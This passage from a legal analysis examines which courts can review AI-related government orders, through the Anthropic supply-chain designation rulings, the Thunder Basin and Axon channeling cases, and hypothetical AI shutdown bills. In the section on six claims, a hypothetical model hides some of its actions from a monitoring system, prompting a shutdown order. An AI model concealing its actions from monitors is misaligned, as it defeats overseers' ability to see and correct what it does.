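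A safety group that opposes Tamarack's next training run should therefore seek formal entry into the agency's proceeding early. If the agency controls entry, it has some control over who can later sue it. Congress can avoid this with different wording. The broadcast statute lets anyone "aggrieved or whose interests are adversely affected" appeal the grant of a license, and since 1940 that has included competitors. An AI law with the same wording would let outsiders challenge a careless approval, but it would also give rivals a way to slow Tamarack down.

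The nuclear case also shows the value of letting more than one circuit consider an issue. The Tenth Circuit had dismissed New Mexico's challenge to the same license because the state was not a party, and the Fifth Circuit then accepted a challenge from Texas. The conflict gave the Supreme Court a strong reason to take the case.

### Two designations on one day

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms. The department had used the company's Claude models since 2024 under a contract that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 it asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and Anthropic publicly refused.

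On February 27 President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to label the company a supply-chain risk and declared that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal paperwork came on March 3 and relied on two statutes. 10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems, and the department named no special court when it used this statute. 41 U.S.C. 4713 lets any agency head exclude a supplier from a wider range of information technology. Under section 1327, the review clause described earlier, challenges to section 4713 exclusions can go only to the D.C. Circuit. On March 9, Anthropic filed a lawsuit in the Northern District of California and a petition for review in the D.C. Circuit.

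### The ruling in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. It suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by any lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

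Lin gave her final reasons on August 27 in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The four-page memorandum behind the designation described the company's risk level as rising because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had publicly complained of its "arrogance". The usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Lin therefore did not believe that the contract dispute alone would have led to the same punishment.

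The timing also undermined the claim that Anthropic posed a danger. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic that a deal was "very close".

On due process, Lin held that the government should have warned Anthropic and let it respond before acting. The memorandum was based on the assumption that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government did not dispute this and instead raised the concern that the company might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin thought an earlier exchange could have cleared up the misunderstanding. She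 relied partly on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required notice before the Pentagon listed a company as a Chinese military company.

The designation also failed under the statute. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. The secretary also had to consider less intrusive measures first, but the record contained no discussion of any.

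Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, but Lin otherwise ruled for the company against most of the agencies it had sued. She decided that the designation should be canceled and rejected the government's request to leave it in force while officials reconsidered it.

### The rulings in Washington

The D.C. Circuit moved more slowly and was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. Anthropic asked for a stay on March 11, and the court denied it on April 8 in its *Order* (2026). The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they described it as mainly financial and thought it was outweighed by the problem of forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier "during an active military conflict". They did not decide whether Anthropic was likely to win or whether section 1327 allowed stays.

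The same order set a fast schedule and asked the parties three questions, two of them about whether the Pentagon had yet taken an action that section 1327 lets the court review. Anthropic had filed in the only court the statute allowed but could not be sure it had filed at the right time. When the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, the company filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court combined the two petitions and took further briefs until early August.

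The remaining question, a technical one, was whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. A trial judge could have heard testimony from engineers on this. The appellate judges had briefs, a four-volume appendix and half an hour of argument on May 19. The government's lawyer argued that the central problem was trust and that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who doesn't trust a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

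On September 25, 200 days after the first petition, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. They found ample support for the exclusion. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A recent disagreement about Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether it would work as needed.

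Lin had considered similar incidents and found them much less significant. In her account, a health agency had trouble because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked about the use of Claude in a military operation, but the company did nothing to stop it and later told the Pentagon it had no objection.

The majority also read Section 4713 broadly. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that these words required a bad motive. The majority held that to manipulate something can mean to control it skillfully, so the test was what the company did, regardless of its motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in the case.

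The majority rejected both of Anthropic's constitutional claims. On free speech, it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that the department had done enough by notifying the company promptly and then letting it contest the decision. Section 4713 allows officials to delay notice when national security is urgently at stake.

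Judge Henderson's dissent focused on the statute. She read the same list of verbs, together with the law's history, as aimed at deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She also objected to the majority's reading because, if enforcing a restriction counts as manipulation, any contractor that openly insists on limits the department considers unreasonable is certain to pose a supply-chain risk.

Her argument seems stronger on the text. Sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions are hostile acts, and courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the examples before it. But Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it included extracting data, which somebody could do without malice, so the majority's reading isn't absurd. Because of section 1327, that reading now governs suppliers throughout the country.

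### How much of the split came from venue

The two cases differed in several ways besides location, so they are not a reliable test of whether San Francisco judges protect AI companies and Washington judges defer to the Pentagon.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at the end of the definition | Otherwise subvert | Otherwise manipulate |
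| Notice to the supplier in the statute | No advance notice required | Required, with an exception for urgent cases |
| Actions under review | The president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| First ruling on interim relief | Injunction after 17 days | Stay denied after 30 days |
| Final ruling by that court | For Anthropic on most claims after 171 days | For the Pentagon after 200 days |

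A judge could agree with Lin about section 3252 and with Katsas about section 4713 without contradiction. Lin was also reviewing much broader actions than the D.C. Circuit, which was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The government eventually conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

The two courts also had different records. Lin considered evidence from outside the agency's file, including the "very close" email, partly because she suspected the official reasons were a pretext. She also had concessions the government made later in the case. The appellate judges had statements from Anthropic's executives as well as the Pentagon's papers, but nobody had tested those statements at a hearing, and the court had no trial judge's findings in its own case.

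The two courts can be compared most fairly on the free-speech claims. Both asked whether the Pentagon had punished the company for what it said, and both had the background to the contract dispute. The comparison is still imperfect, because Lin drew much of her evidence of motive from the president's and Hegseth's posts, which were among the actions she was reviewing.

The judges' general outlook probably mattered as well. At the May argument, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao saw this as a reason to worry about the supplier. Lin noted that the government had conceded that every comparable AI model is a black box, and concluded that this could not justify singling out Anthropic. Venue rules do not produce either view, but exclusive venue determines how many judges get a chance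 to disagree. Geography cannot explain everything either, since Henderson also sits in Washington.

Lin finished her case 29 days before the D.C. Circuit finished its own, which is also evidence against the assumption that exclusive appellate review is faster. The D.C. Circuit case was one step closer to the Supreme Court by then, but the trial court was quicker in the first few weeks, which matter most to a company seeking emergency relief.

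Congress could have avoided some of the confusion. Section 1327 made review exclusive for only one of the two statutes the Pentagon could use. The FRONTIER Act is more careful. It sends every suit over a final order to one court and bars the use of other federal powers for the same emergency. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could pair a shutdown order with an export restriction, and the developer would again have to sue in two courts.

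### The case since September

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argued that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's ruling.

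Full-court rehearings are rare. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch, and predicted that it would rehear this case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements described a different kind of threat. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

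The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force in the meantime, and Lin's judgment on the other statute can't lift it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not reinstate the government-wide ban or the boycott by military contractors.

Anthropic does not need to go to the Supreme Court yet. If the D.C. Circuit refuses a rehearing, the company will have 90 days from the refusal to ask the justices to take the case. The Ninth Circuit may rule first. The parties paused the government's appeal there only until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and any appeal from Lin's August judgment would go to the same court. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with her that the Pentagon retaliated, the justices would face conflicting rulings from two courts of appeals on the same events, which is possible only because one of the two statutes left the choice of court open.

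## The Thunder Basin test: which claims must take the special route

A developer facing an order under the AI Kill Switch Act might also have to guess which court could hear its case. The bill lets the company petition the D.C. Circuit but does not expressly bar suits in district court. If Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, sued in district court, government lawyers would ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge would then apply the implied channeling test from *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) to decide whether the bill implicitly requires the claim to go to the D.C. Circuit. Courts don't need this test when a statute expressly bars district court suits.

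The test has two steps. The judge first decides whether the statute as a whole makes Congress's intent to keep cases out of district court "fairly discernible". A hearing inside the agency followed by review in a court of appeals usually satisfies this step. The judge then decides whether Congress meant the particular claim to follow that route. Three factors each favor the district court: closing it would cut off all meaningful judicial review, the claim is "wholly collateral" to the review scheme (it concerns something other than the disputes the scheme exists to settle), or the claim lies outside the agency's expertise.

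In the D.C. Circuit, a challenger who wants to stay in district court has the burden at the second step. Judge Rao noted in the postal case that judges there use the factors as guideposts rather than as a formula.

### The cases before Axon

Thunder Basin ran a surface coal mine in Wyoming. Federal mine safety law lets miners choose representatives to accompany government inspectors, and the company's nonunion workforce chose two union officials who did not work at the mine. The company refused to post their names and sued in district court before the government had cited it. It argued that labor law let it keep union organizers off its property, and that the government was denying it due process by making it obey or risk daily fines before it got a hearing.

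The mine safety law let a mine operator contest a citation before an independent review commission and then in a court of appeals. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the company had to use this route. The labor-law argument depended on what the mine safety law required, which the commission interpreted regularly. The court of appeals could decide the constitutional argument. The fines could grow large, but the company would not have to pay until the commission and the court had ruled.

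*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) reached the opposite result. The board, which regulates auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had criticized a small Nevada accounting firm's audits and opened an investigation. The firm argued that the board was unconstitutional because two layers of protection from removal left the president with too little control. Only the SEC could remove the board's members, and only for good cause, while the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause.

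Securities law let courts of appeals review the SEC's orders, but much of the board's work never led to such an order. The government suggested that the firm could break a rule, accept a penalty and appeal it. Chief Justice Roberts refused to make the firm "bet the farm" in this way. The claim also had nothing to do with auditing standards, and the SEC had no special knowledge of the separation of powers. The firm could therefore sue in district court, as it had done. In the same opinion, the Court held that the two layers of protection were unconstitutional.

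*Elgin v. Department of Treasury* (2012) began after the government dismissed Michael Elgin, an Internal Revenue Service employee, because he had never registered for the military draft. He argued that the draft law discriminated by sex because it did not apply to women. Federal employees ordinarily contest a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board and then in the Federal Circuit, a specialized court of appeals. The board believed it had no power to strike down a statute, so Elgin went to district court.

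Six justices held that Elgin had to take his case to the board. Justice Thomas wrote that review was still meaningful because the Federal Circuit could decide the constitutional question even if the board could not. He added that Elgin wanted his job and back pay, relief the board routinely handles, and that the board might resolve the case on another ground, leaving no need to decide whether the draft law was constitutional. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Kagan, dissented, objecting to sending a purely constitutional claim to a board that could not rule on it.

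After *Elgin*, a developer can't get into district court just by calling its claim constitutional. It has to show why the prescribed route would fail for that kind of claim.

### Axon and the "here-and-now injury"

Kagan wrote the majority opinion eleven years later in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC*, which combined two cases. In one, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had challenged Axon's purchase of its closest competitor. In the other, the SEC had charged Michelle Cochran, an accountant, with leaving parts of audit checklists blank. An administrative law judge fined her $22,500 and banned her from practicing before the SEC for at least five years. After it emerged that the SEC had appointed the judge improperly, the agency scheduled a new hearing before a different one.

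Cochran sued before that hearing began. She and Axon both argued that the agencies' judges unconstitutionally had two layers of protection from removal. Axon added that the FTC could not lawfully act as both prosecutor and judge. These are structural constitutional claims, meaning challenges to how an agency is set up. Both challengers could eventually have gone to a court of appeals, as in *Elgin*.

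The cases differed in the kind of harm claimed. If a court of appeals had ruled for the coal company or for Elgin, it could have canceled the fine or restored the job. Cochran and Axon said they were harmed by having to appear before an unlawful decision-maker, which Kagan called "a here-and-now injury". Review after the hearing would come too late for them, because a court could cancel the agency's order but could not undo the hearing. Axon would have had the same complaint even if it had won before the FTC.

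Kagan limited this reasoning so that it would not cover every unpleasant proceeding. She explained that the cost and disruption of a long agency case do not justify early review, and that nothing in the opinion "portends newfound enthusiasm for interlocutory review", meaning review before a case has ended. The other factors were easier to resolve because the claims challenged the agencies' power to proceed at all, not anything they had done in the proceedings, and neither agency had expertise in the separation of powers. The government argued that a claim aimed at a pending proceeding could not be collateral to it. Kagan replied that this depended on the subject of the claim, not on whether a proceeding had begun.

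All nine justices agreed that the suits could go ahead in district court, but two wrote separately. Thomas joined Kagan's opinion and questioned whether the ordinary agency route is constitutional at all. He wrote that for the first century of the United States, a court that could review an official's decision decided the whole case, whereas now an agency finds the facts and a court of appeals defers to them. Thomas thought this was probably unlawful when the government threatens "core private rights", including property, and he counted the fines and the demand that Axon hand over intellectual property as such threats. Where only a government privilege is at stake, he thought Congress could probably bar review altogether.

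Under that opinion, which no other justice joined, Tamarack would have a stronger claim to a full trial over a shutdown order than over a license denial, because it already owns the model that the order would turn off. The government would describe a license as a privilege that Tamarack never had, though Tamarack could answer that it is only seeking permission to use its own computers.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have abandoned the three factors. He wrote that no one knows what happens when they point in different directions. Congress has given district courts power over cases arising under federal law, and he argued that only Congress can take it away. When Congress wants to do so, he wrote, it "simply tells us", and he cited express bars in banking and Social Security law.

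Cochran's experience supports Gorsuch's complaint about the burden on litigants. She learned of the charges in 2016, and in 2023 the Supreme Court decided only which court could hear her argument. But many older review clauses do not expressly bar suits in district court, because Congress wrote them when it could expect judges to infer that bar. If judges stopped inferring it, as Gorsuch proposes, people could again challenge many agency decisions in dozens of district courts.

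### Does the Kill Switch Act close the district courts?

The postal case is the best recent guide to the first step of the test, since it binds the district court in Washington. The states claimed that the Postal Service had changed its operations without first asking the Postal Regulatory Commission for an advisory opinion. Judge Rao found that the commission's complaint procedure, followed by review in the D.C. Circuit, was a typical special route. The factors did not allow the states to bring their claim in district court instead, because the commission regularly handled complaints about missing advisory opinions and could order the Postal Service to comply.

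The Kill Switch Act's review process is much less detailed. The U.S. House of Representatives draft provides no hearing on the order, and the developer can skip reconsideration and go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Tamarack could argue that three short paragraphs are not the detailed scheme that courts have required before inferring that Congress barred claims from the district courts.

The government would have the better argument on challenges to the order itself. Congress would have had little reason to set a 60-day deadline if the same company had six years to bring the same challenge in district court. The D.C. Circuit also held in 1984, in a case about telephone regulation, that when a statute commits review of an agency's action to a court of appeals, district courts may not hear suits that would affect that court's future jurisdiction. The word "may" in the bill would not help Tamarack,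 because Rao read the same word in the postal law to mean only that nobody has to complain.

A judge would therefore very probably infer that only the D.C. Circuit can review a shutdown order. The inference would not extend much further, because the bill lets only a company "for which there is an order" petition the court, and it creates no special route for challenging the department's rules or penalties.

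The bill also allows earlier court review than the statutes in the four Supreme Court cases. The coal company and Elgin had to go through an agency before reaching any court, but Tamarack could petition the D.C. Circuit on the day it received the order. That makes it harder to argue that the special route provides no meaningful review, even for the kinds of claims that succeeded in *Axon*.

### Six claims against one order

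Suppose the department's analysts conclude that Tamarack's model hid some of its actions from a monitoring system, which is a covered incident under the bill. On June 1 the Secretary orders the company to shut the model down. The department then begins a hearing on penalties because it believes Tamarack complied a day late. Tamarack files six claims in district court.

| Claim | Factor that decides | Probable court | Confidence |
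|---|---|---|---|
| No covered incident occurred | Whether the claim is collateral | D.C. Circuit | Very high |
| The order is disproportionate | Agency expertise | D.C. Circuit | Very high |
| The order is retaliation for speech | Meaningful review | D.C. Circuit | Fairly high |
| The definition of covered technology is vague | Meaningful review | D.C. Circuit after an order; district court before one | High after an order, moderate before |
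| The adjudicators are unlawfully shielded from removal | Meaningful review | District court, for the penalty hearing | High |
| The agency is both prosecutor and judge | Meaningful review | District court for the penalty hearing; probably the D.C. Circuit for the order | High for the hearing, low for the order |

Tamarack claims that no covered incident occurred, because a software fault deleted the logs and the model hid nothing. The Secretary had to decide whether there was a covered incident before issuing the order, so this claim can't be collateral to review of the order. Tamarack would do better to put its engineers' evidence into a reconsideration request within 48 hours, since the D.C. Circuit will mostly look at the department's file.

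**Disproportionate order.** The bill requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Tamarack argues that the order failed this requirement because the Secretary could have slowed the model or switched off one capability. Deciding whether a partial restriction would have contained the danger takes technical knowledge that Congress evidently expected the department to have. Tamarack's losses do not exempt this claim from the special route, since Rao recognized no general exception for irreparable harm.

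**Retaliation.** Tamarack's chief executive had criticized the department a week earlier. *Elgin* suggests that the company must still go to the D.C. Circuit, which can cancel the order if it was punishment for speech. A company might argue that the threat of further orders is a "here-and-now injury" because it is silencing the company now. In the Fourth Circuit's *National Association of Immigration Judges v. Owen* (2025), Judge Berner rejected a similar argument from government employees. She read *Axon* as covering challenges to an agency's structure or existence, but the employees were challenging a workplace policy.

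Tamarack has a better argument about evidence. Retaliation cases often depend on internal emails, and the D.C. Circuit has no ordinary way to obtain them. In *McNary v. Haitian Refugee Center* (1991), the Supreme Court let immigrant farmworkers challenge an agency's general practices in district court, partly because a court of appeals would have seen only individual application files. But Tamarack is challenging a single order, and the D.C. Circuit decided Anthropic's free-speech claim on a petition for review in September. If Tamarack were challenging a wider campaign, such as a presidential order to every agency, that part of its case would fall outside the bill's special route.

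The bill's definition of covered systems is vague. It covers systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at "the prevailing market price" of cloud computing, as the Secretary determines. Because prices change, Tamarack's training run might have cost $110 million when it began and $95 million by the time of the order. The bill does not specify which date counts or whether to include failed experiments.

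Once an order exists, Tamarack can raise this objection in the D.C. Circuit. The objection challenges the statute, as Elgin's did, and the department may be able to resolve it by adopting a clearer definition. Tamarack can't use the petition before there is an order. If the department's rules already required Tamarack to build shutdown controls, a district court could probably hear the claim, since the company should not have to provoke an order to find out whether the law covers it. The government would respond that the dispute is too hypothetical until officials apply the definition to the company.

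**Protected adjudicators.** A claim that adjudicators are unconstitutionally protected from removal would probably fail against the shutdown order, because the officials responsible for the order have no such protection. For penalties, the bill requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing but does not specify who presides. If the department used an administrative law judge, Tamarack could make the same argument as Cochran. A district court could hear it immediately because the bill provides no special route for penalties. Even if a judge inferred one, *Axon* would exempt this claim from it.

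The department could avoid the problem by choosing a hearing officer it can freely remove, but Tamarack would then have more reason to doubt the officer's independence.

Tamarack could object that the same officials act as prosecutor and judge, since they can subpoena and investigate the company, decide that it broke the law and impose the penalty. Axon made this objection too, so Tamarack could bring it in district court while the penalty hearing was pending.

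If the claim is aimed at the shutdown order, it raises Gorsuch's question about conflicting factors. It is collateral to whether the model misbehaved, and the department has no expertise in the separation of powers. But the D.C. Circuit can hear it right away, which removes the delay that mattered so much in *Axon*. Berner described meaningful review as the most important factor, and few judges would want to split one emergency between two courts, so the claim seems more likely to belong in the D.C. Circuit. It is not strong in either court, because in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge the same charges.

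The FRONTIER Act is clearer about where a developer can bring the last three claims. Under its exception for constitutional claims, a developer could argue from the first day that section 8 is too vague or gives one official incompatible roles. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer could argue for months about where to raise the same objections.

An early win on that argument would not make the developer safe. The states in the postal case obtained an injunction in 2020 and argued that it made a complaint to the commission pointless. Rao replied that they could have dropped their suit, given up the injunction and filed the complaint. Tamarack could avoid that problem by filing a petition in the D.C. Circuit by July 31, even if a district judge had already ruled in its favor.

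### When the agency behind the channel stops working

The *Thunder Basin* cases assume that the agency on the prescribed route is available to hear complaints. A dispute about immigration judges has tested that assumption. These judges are Justice Department employees, and since 2017 the department has restricted what they may say in public about immigration. The 2021 policy requires them to seek approval for speeches that relate to their duties. One judge asked in November for permission to teach a law school course the following spring and had received no answer by the end of the year.

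Their association sued in 2020. A district judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the Civil Service Reform Act, the law that had governed Elgin's firing, requires employees to take such complaints first to the Special Counsel, who investigates personnel abuses. The Special Counsel may take the complaint to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the Federal Circuit can review the board's decision.

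By the time the appeal was decided, President Trump had removed the Special Counsel and two of the board's three members, leaving the board without the quorum it needs to act. In June 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that the judges' claims belonged in this channel, but it questioned whether the channel still existed in the form Congress had intended. Berner pointed to a 1978 Senate report calling for a "strong and independent" board and Special Counsel. She reasoned that Congress had kept employees out of district court only because they would get adequate, independent review elsewhere. The court sent the case back for the district judge to determine whether the system was still working.

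The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene. Chief Justice Roberts paused the ruling on December 5, 2025, and two weeks later the full Court let the ruling take effect, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Association of Immigration Judges v. Neal*. On May 26, 2026, in an unsigned opinion published with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026), the justices reversed the Fourth Circuit on procedural grounds without hearing argument. The association had accepted that the civil service law requires covered claims to take the special route and had argued only that its own claims were not covered. The Fourth Circuit had raised the broader question itself, without asking either side about it.

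Thomas, joined by Justice Barrett, would have gone further. He wrote that the president could not change what a statute means by removing officials, and he quoted an older case: "Conditions may have changed, but the statute has not." If Congress dislikes how the system now works, it can amend the statute.

He has a practical point. The board had already lacked a quorum from early 2017 to early 2022. If vacancies allowed district courts to hear employees' cases, that power would have started and stopped as board members left and were replaced. But his argument from the unchanging statute is weaker here than it would be if the civil service law expressly barred these cases from district court. The Supreme Court inferred the bar from Congress's purpose in creating the board, so it is reasonable to ask whether that purpose still holds when the board cannot act.

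The other seven justices did not address that question. Vladeck, a law professor, argues in *Bonus 230* that Barrett's decision to join Thomas is an ominous sign for people who want to bypass agencies that no longer function, because Barrett often casts the deciding vote in these cases.

The Fourth Circuit dismissed the case in August 2026 without ruling on the speech policy. The dismissal was without prejudice, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Fourth Circuit Dismisses Challenge to Government Policy Silencing Immigration Judges*, so the judges may sue again. The institute, which represents them, filed a new Supreme Court petition on November 17. The institute's *Immigration Judges Return to Supreme Court, Seeking Right to Challenge Gag Order* describes the petition as more focused because the ruling on whether the system still works no longer stands.

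In its new petition, the immigration judges' association argues that the route may never reach a court even when every office is filled. Gooding (2026), in *Immigration judges make First Amendment appeal to Supreme Court*, explained that the Special Counsel can decline to take a complaint to the board, and the judges say that their speech is being suppressed in the meantime. The Fourth Circuit answered in 2025 that the association had never filed a complaint, so nobody knew what the Special Counsel would do with one. Wagner (2026), in *‘Gagged’ immigration judges return to Supreme Court, asserting ‘First Amendment black hole’*, reported that the association now says the courts of appeals disagree. Such a disagreement would give the justices more reason to take the case.

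### An AI agency without a quorum

The two House bills largely avoid this problem because they give their powers to cabinet secretaries, and an acting official can usually fill a vacancy. A future licensing law might instead create a commission, as Congress did for nuclear power. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs three members to act and the president has removed three. Tamarack's application to train its next model is pending.

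The commission can neither grant nor deny the license, so the licensing requirement works as a ban. Tamarack has no denial to challenge. It could ask the court of appeals to order a decision because of unreasonable delay, but two commissioners could not lawfully issue one.

Under the Fourth Circuit's 2025 reasoning, Tamarack could ask a district judge to find that the channel had stopped working. The Supreme Court has reversed that decision, so it has no force as precedent, but another company could still make the argument if it raised the point properly from the start. Under Thomas's reasoning, the channel would remain exclusive, and Tamarack would have to wait for the president and the Senate to fill the seats. Either way, a district judge couldn't issue the license. At most, the judge could order the government not to punish Tamarack for training without one.

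A commission without a quorum probably can't issue a valid shutdown order. The Supreme Court held in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) that two members of the labor board could not decide cases under a law that required three. But if the commission ordered a shutdown before it lost its quorum, and the law required an internal appeal before any petition for review, the order would remain in force while the commission lacked enough members to decide the appeal.

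Here Tamarack should rely on the meaningful-review factor. It could accept that the channel is generally exclusive and show that the channel provides no court review of this order. It would then not need to argue that Congress's intent had changed, the argument Thomas attacked. It should file the internal appeal first, because the immigration judges' failure to complain to the Special Counsel counted against them.

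Congress can prevent most of this with one sentence that treats a failure to act as a decision. Under the postal law, a complaint that the commission ignores for 90 days counts as dismissed. The Kill Switch Act does the same for reconsideration requests. With such a rule, Tamarack could petition a court of appeals even if every seat on the commission were empty. But the court would have no explanation from the commission to review, and if the court set aside an automatic license denial, nobody would be there to reconsider the application.

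## Clauses that expressly bar courts from hearing a claim

Congress can avoid the uncertainty of the *Thunder Basin* test by writing an express bar, a statutory provision that prohibits a court from hearing a claim. Some express bars only delay a lawsuit until the agency has finished. Others send every challenge to one court. A few leave the challenger with no court, and judges look hard for ways to avoid that result.

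Section 8(k) of the FRONTIER Act would bar most claims until a final order is issued, and would then require them to be brought in Washington. No court could hear those claims if the provisional order lapsed before a final order was issued.

### Delaying a claim or moving it

In *Illinois Council*, the 2000 Medicare case, the nursing homes sued before any penalty was imposed. They argued that the penalty rules were too vague, denied them due process and went beyond what Congress had authorized. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that they had to go through Medicare's own procedure first. The agency might lack the power to decide some of these objections, but the court that later reviewed its decision could decide all of them.

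Justice Breyer accepted that the delay would hurt some homes, but asked whether hardship was so common among the homes covered by the statute that the delay amounted to a denial of all review. Judge Wiener (2025) relied on the same distinction between delay and denial in *Moats v. National Credit Union Administration Board*. Courts strongly presume that Congress did not mean to abolish review, but that presumption offers little protection against delayed review.

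Tamarack's own losses during a 45-day provisional order would therefore not get it into court early. It would need to show that most developers in its position would lose their customers before a judge could act, or that the Secretary often let provisional orders lapse without issuing a final order.

The wording of a bar also affects which claims it blocks. In *McNary*, the 1991 farmworkers' case, the immigration statute barred review of "a determination respecting an application" except when a court of appeals reviewed a deportation order. The farmworkers challenged general practices, such as interviewing applicants without competent interpreters. The Supreme Court read "a determination" to mean one decision on one application, so the bar did not cover their suit. Justice Stevens pointed out that Congress knew how to write a broader clause.

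The House draft of the FRONTIER Act would mostly prevent developers from using *McNary* to get around its limits on judicial review. Suppose Tamarack objects to how Commerce runs all its hearings, perhaps because the officers never accept a developer's own test results. Under *McNary*, it could argue that it is challenging a practice and not an order. But the draft gives the Washington district court exclusive power over any court order "otherwise affecting the effectiveness or enforcement" of an emergency order. A judge in San Francisco could perhaps criticize the practice, but could not order Tamarack's model switched back on because of it.

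### The banking law since *Axon*

Justice Gorsuch cited 12 U.S.C. 1818(i)(1) in *Axon* as one of several express bars. It protects the enforcement proceedings of federal bank regulators. With listed exceptions, it provides that "no court shall have jurisdiction to affect by injunction or otherwise" a regulator's notice or order. A judge inside the agency hears the case, the agency's board decides it, and the banker then has 30 days to seek review in a court of appeals.

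*Axon* let structural constitutional claims go to district court, but the securities and trade laws in that case contained no express bar. Bankers soon tested whether district courts could hear the same claims despite the express bar in banking law.

Cornelius Burgess, a former bank chief executive, had been fighting the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) since 2010. In 2017 its board removed him from his post, banned him from banking and fined him $200,000. A court suspended that order because the agency had probably appointed its judge improperly, and Burgess got a new hearing before a different judge, who recommended the same penalties. Before the board could act again, he sued in district court, arguing that the board and its judges were unlawfully protected from removal and that he had a right to a jury. The district judge thought the jury claim would probably succeed and stopped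 the proceeding.

The Fifth Circuit reversed in August 2025. In *Burgess v. Whang*, Judge Wiener (2025) concluded that the court did not need to apply the *Thunder Basin* factors, because the statute's text barred the district court from hearing any claim that would interfere with the FDIC's order. He also concluded that the Constitution did not require an exception, since Burgess could raise his objections in a court of appeals after the final order.

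On the same day, Wiener's panel rejected a similar suit by Jeffrey Moats, who had run a credit union in south Texas. Moats argued that a bar on district court suits must mention section 1331, the statute that gives those courts their general power over federal claims. Wiener replied that Congress need not use "magic words" to bar such suits.

A federal judge in Kansas reached the same result when CBW Bank tried to stop an FDIC penalty case. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the court held that structural claims need no separate analysis when Congress has explicitly removed jurisdiction. CBW's appeal could have led a second court of appeals to rule, but the bank settled, and the Tenth Circuit paused the case in January 2026 (Hill, 2026, *10th Circ. Halts Kan. Bank's $20M FDIC Appeal For Settlement*).

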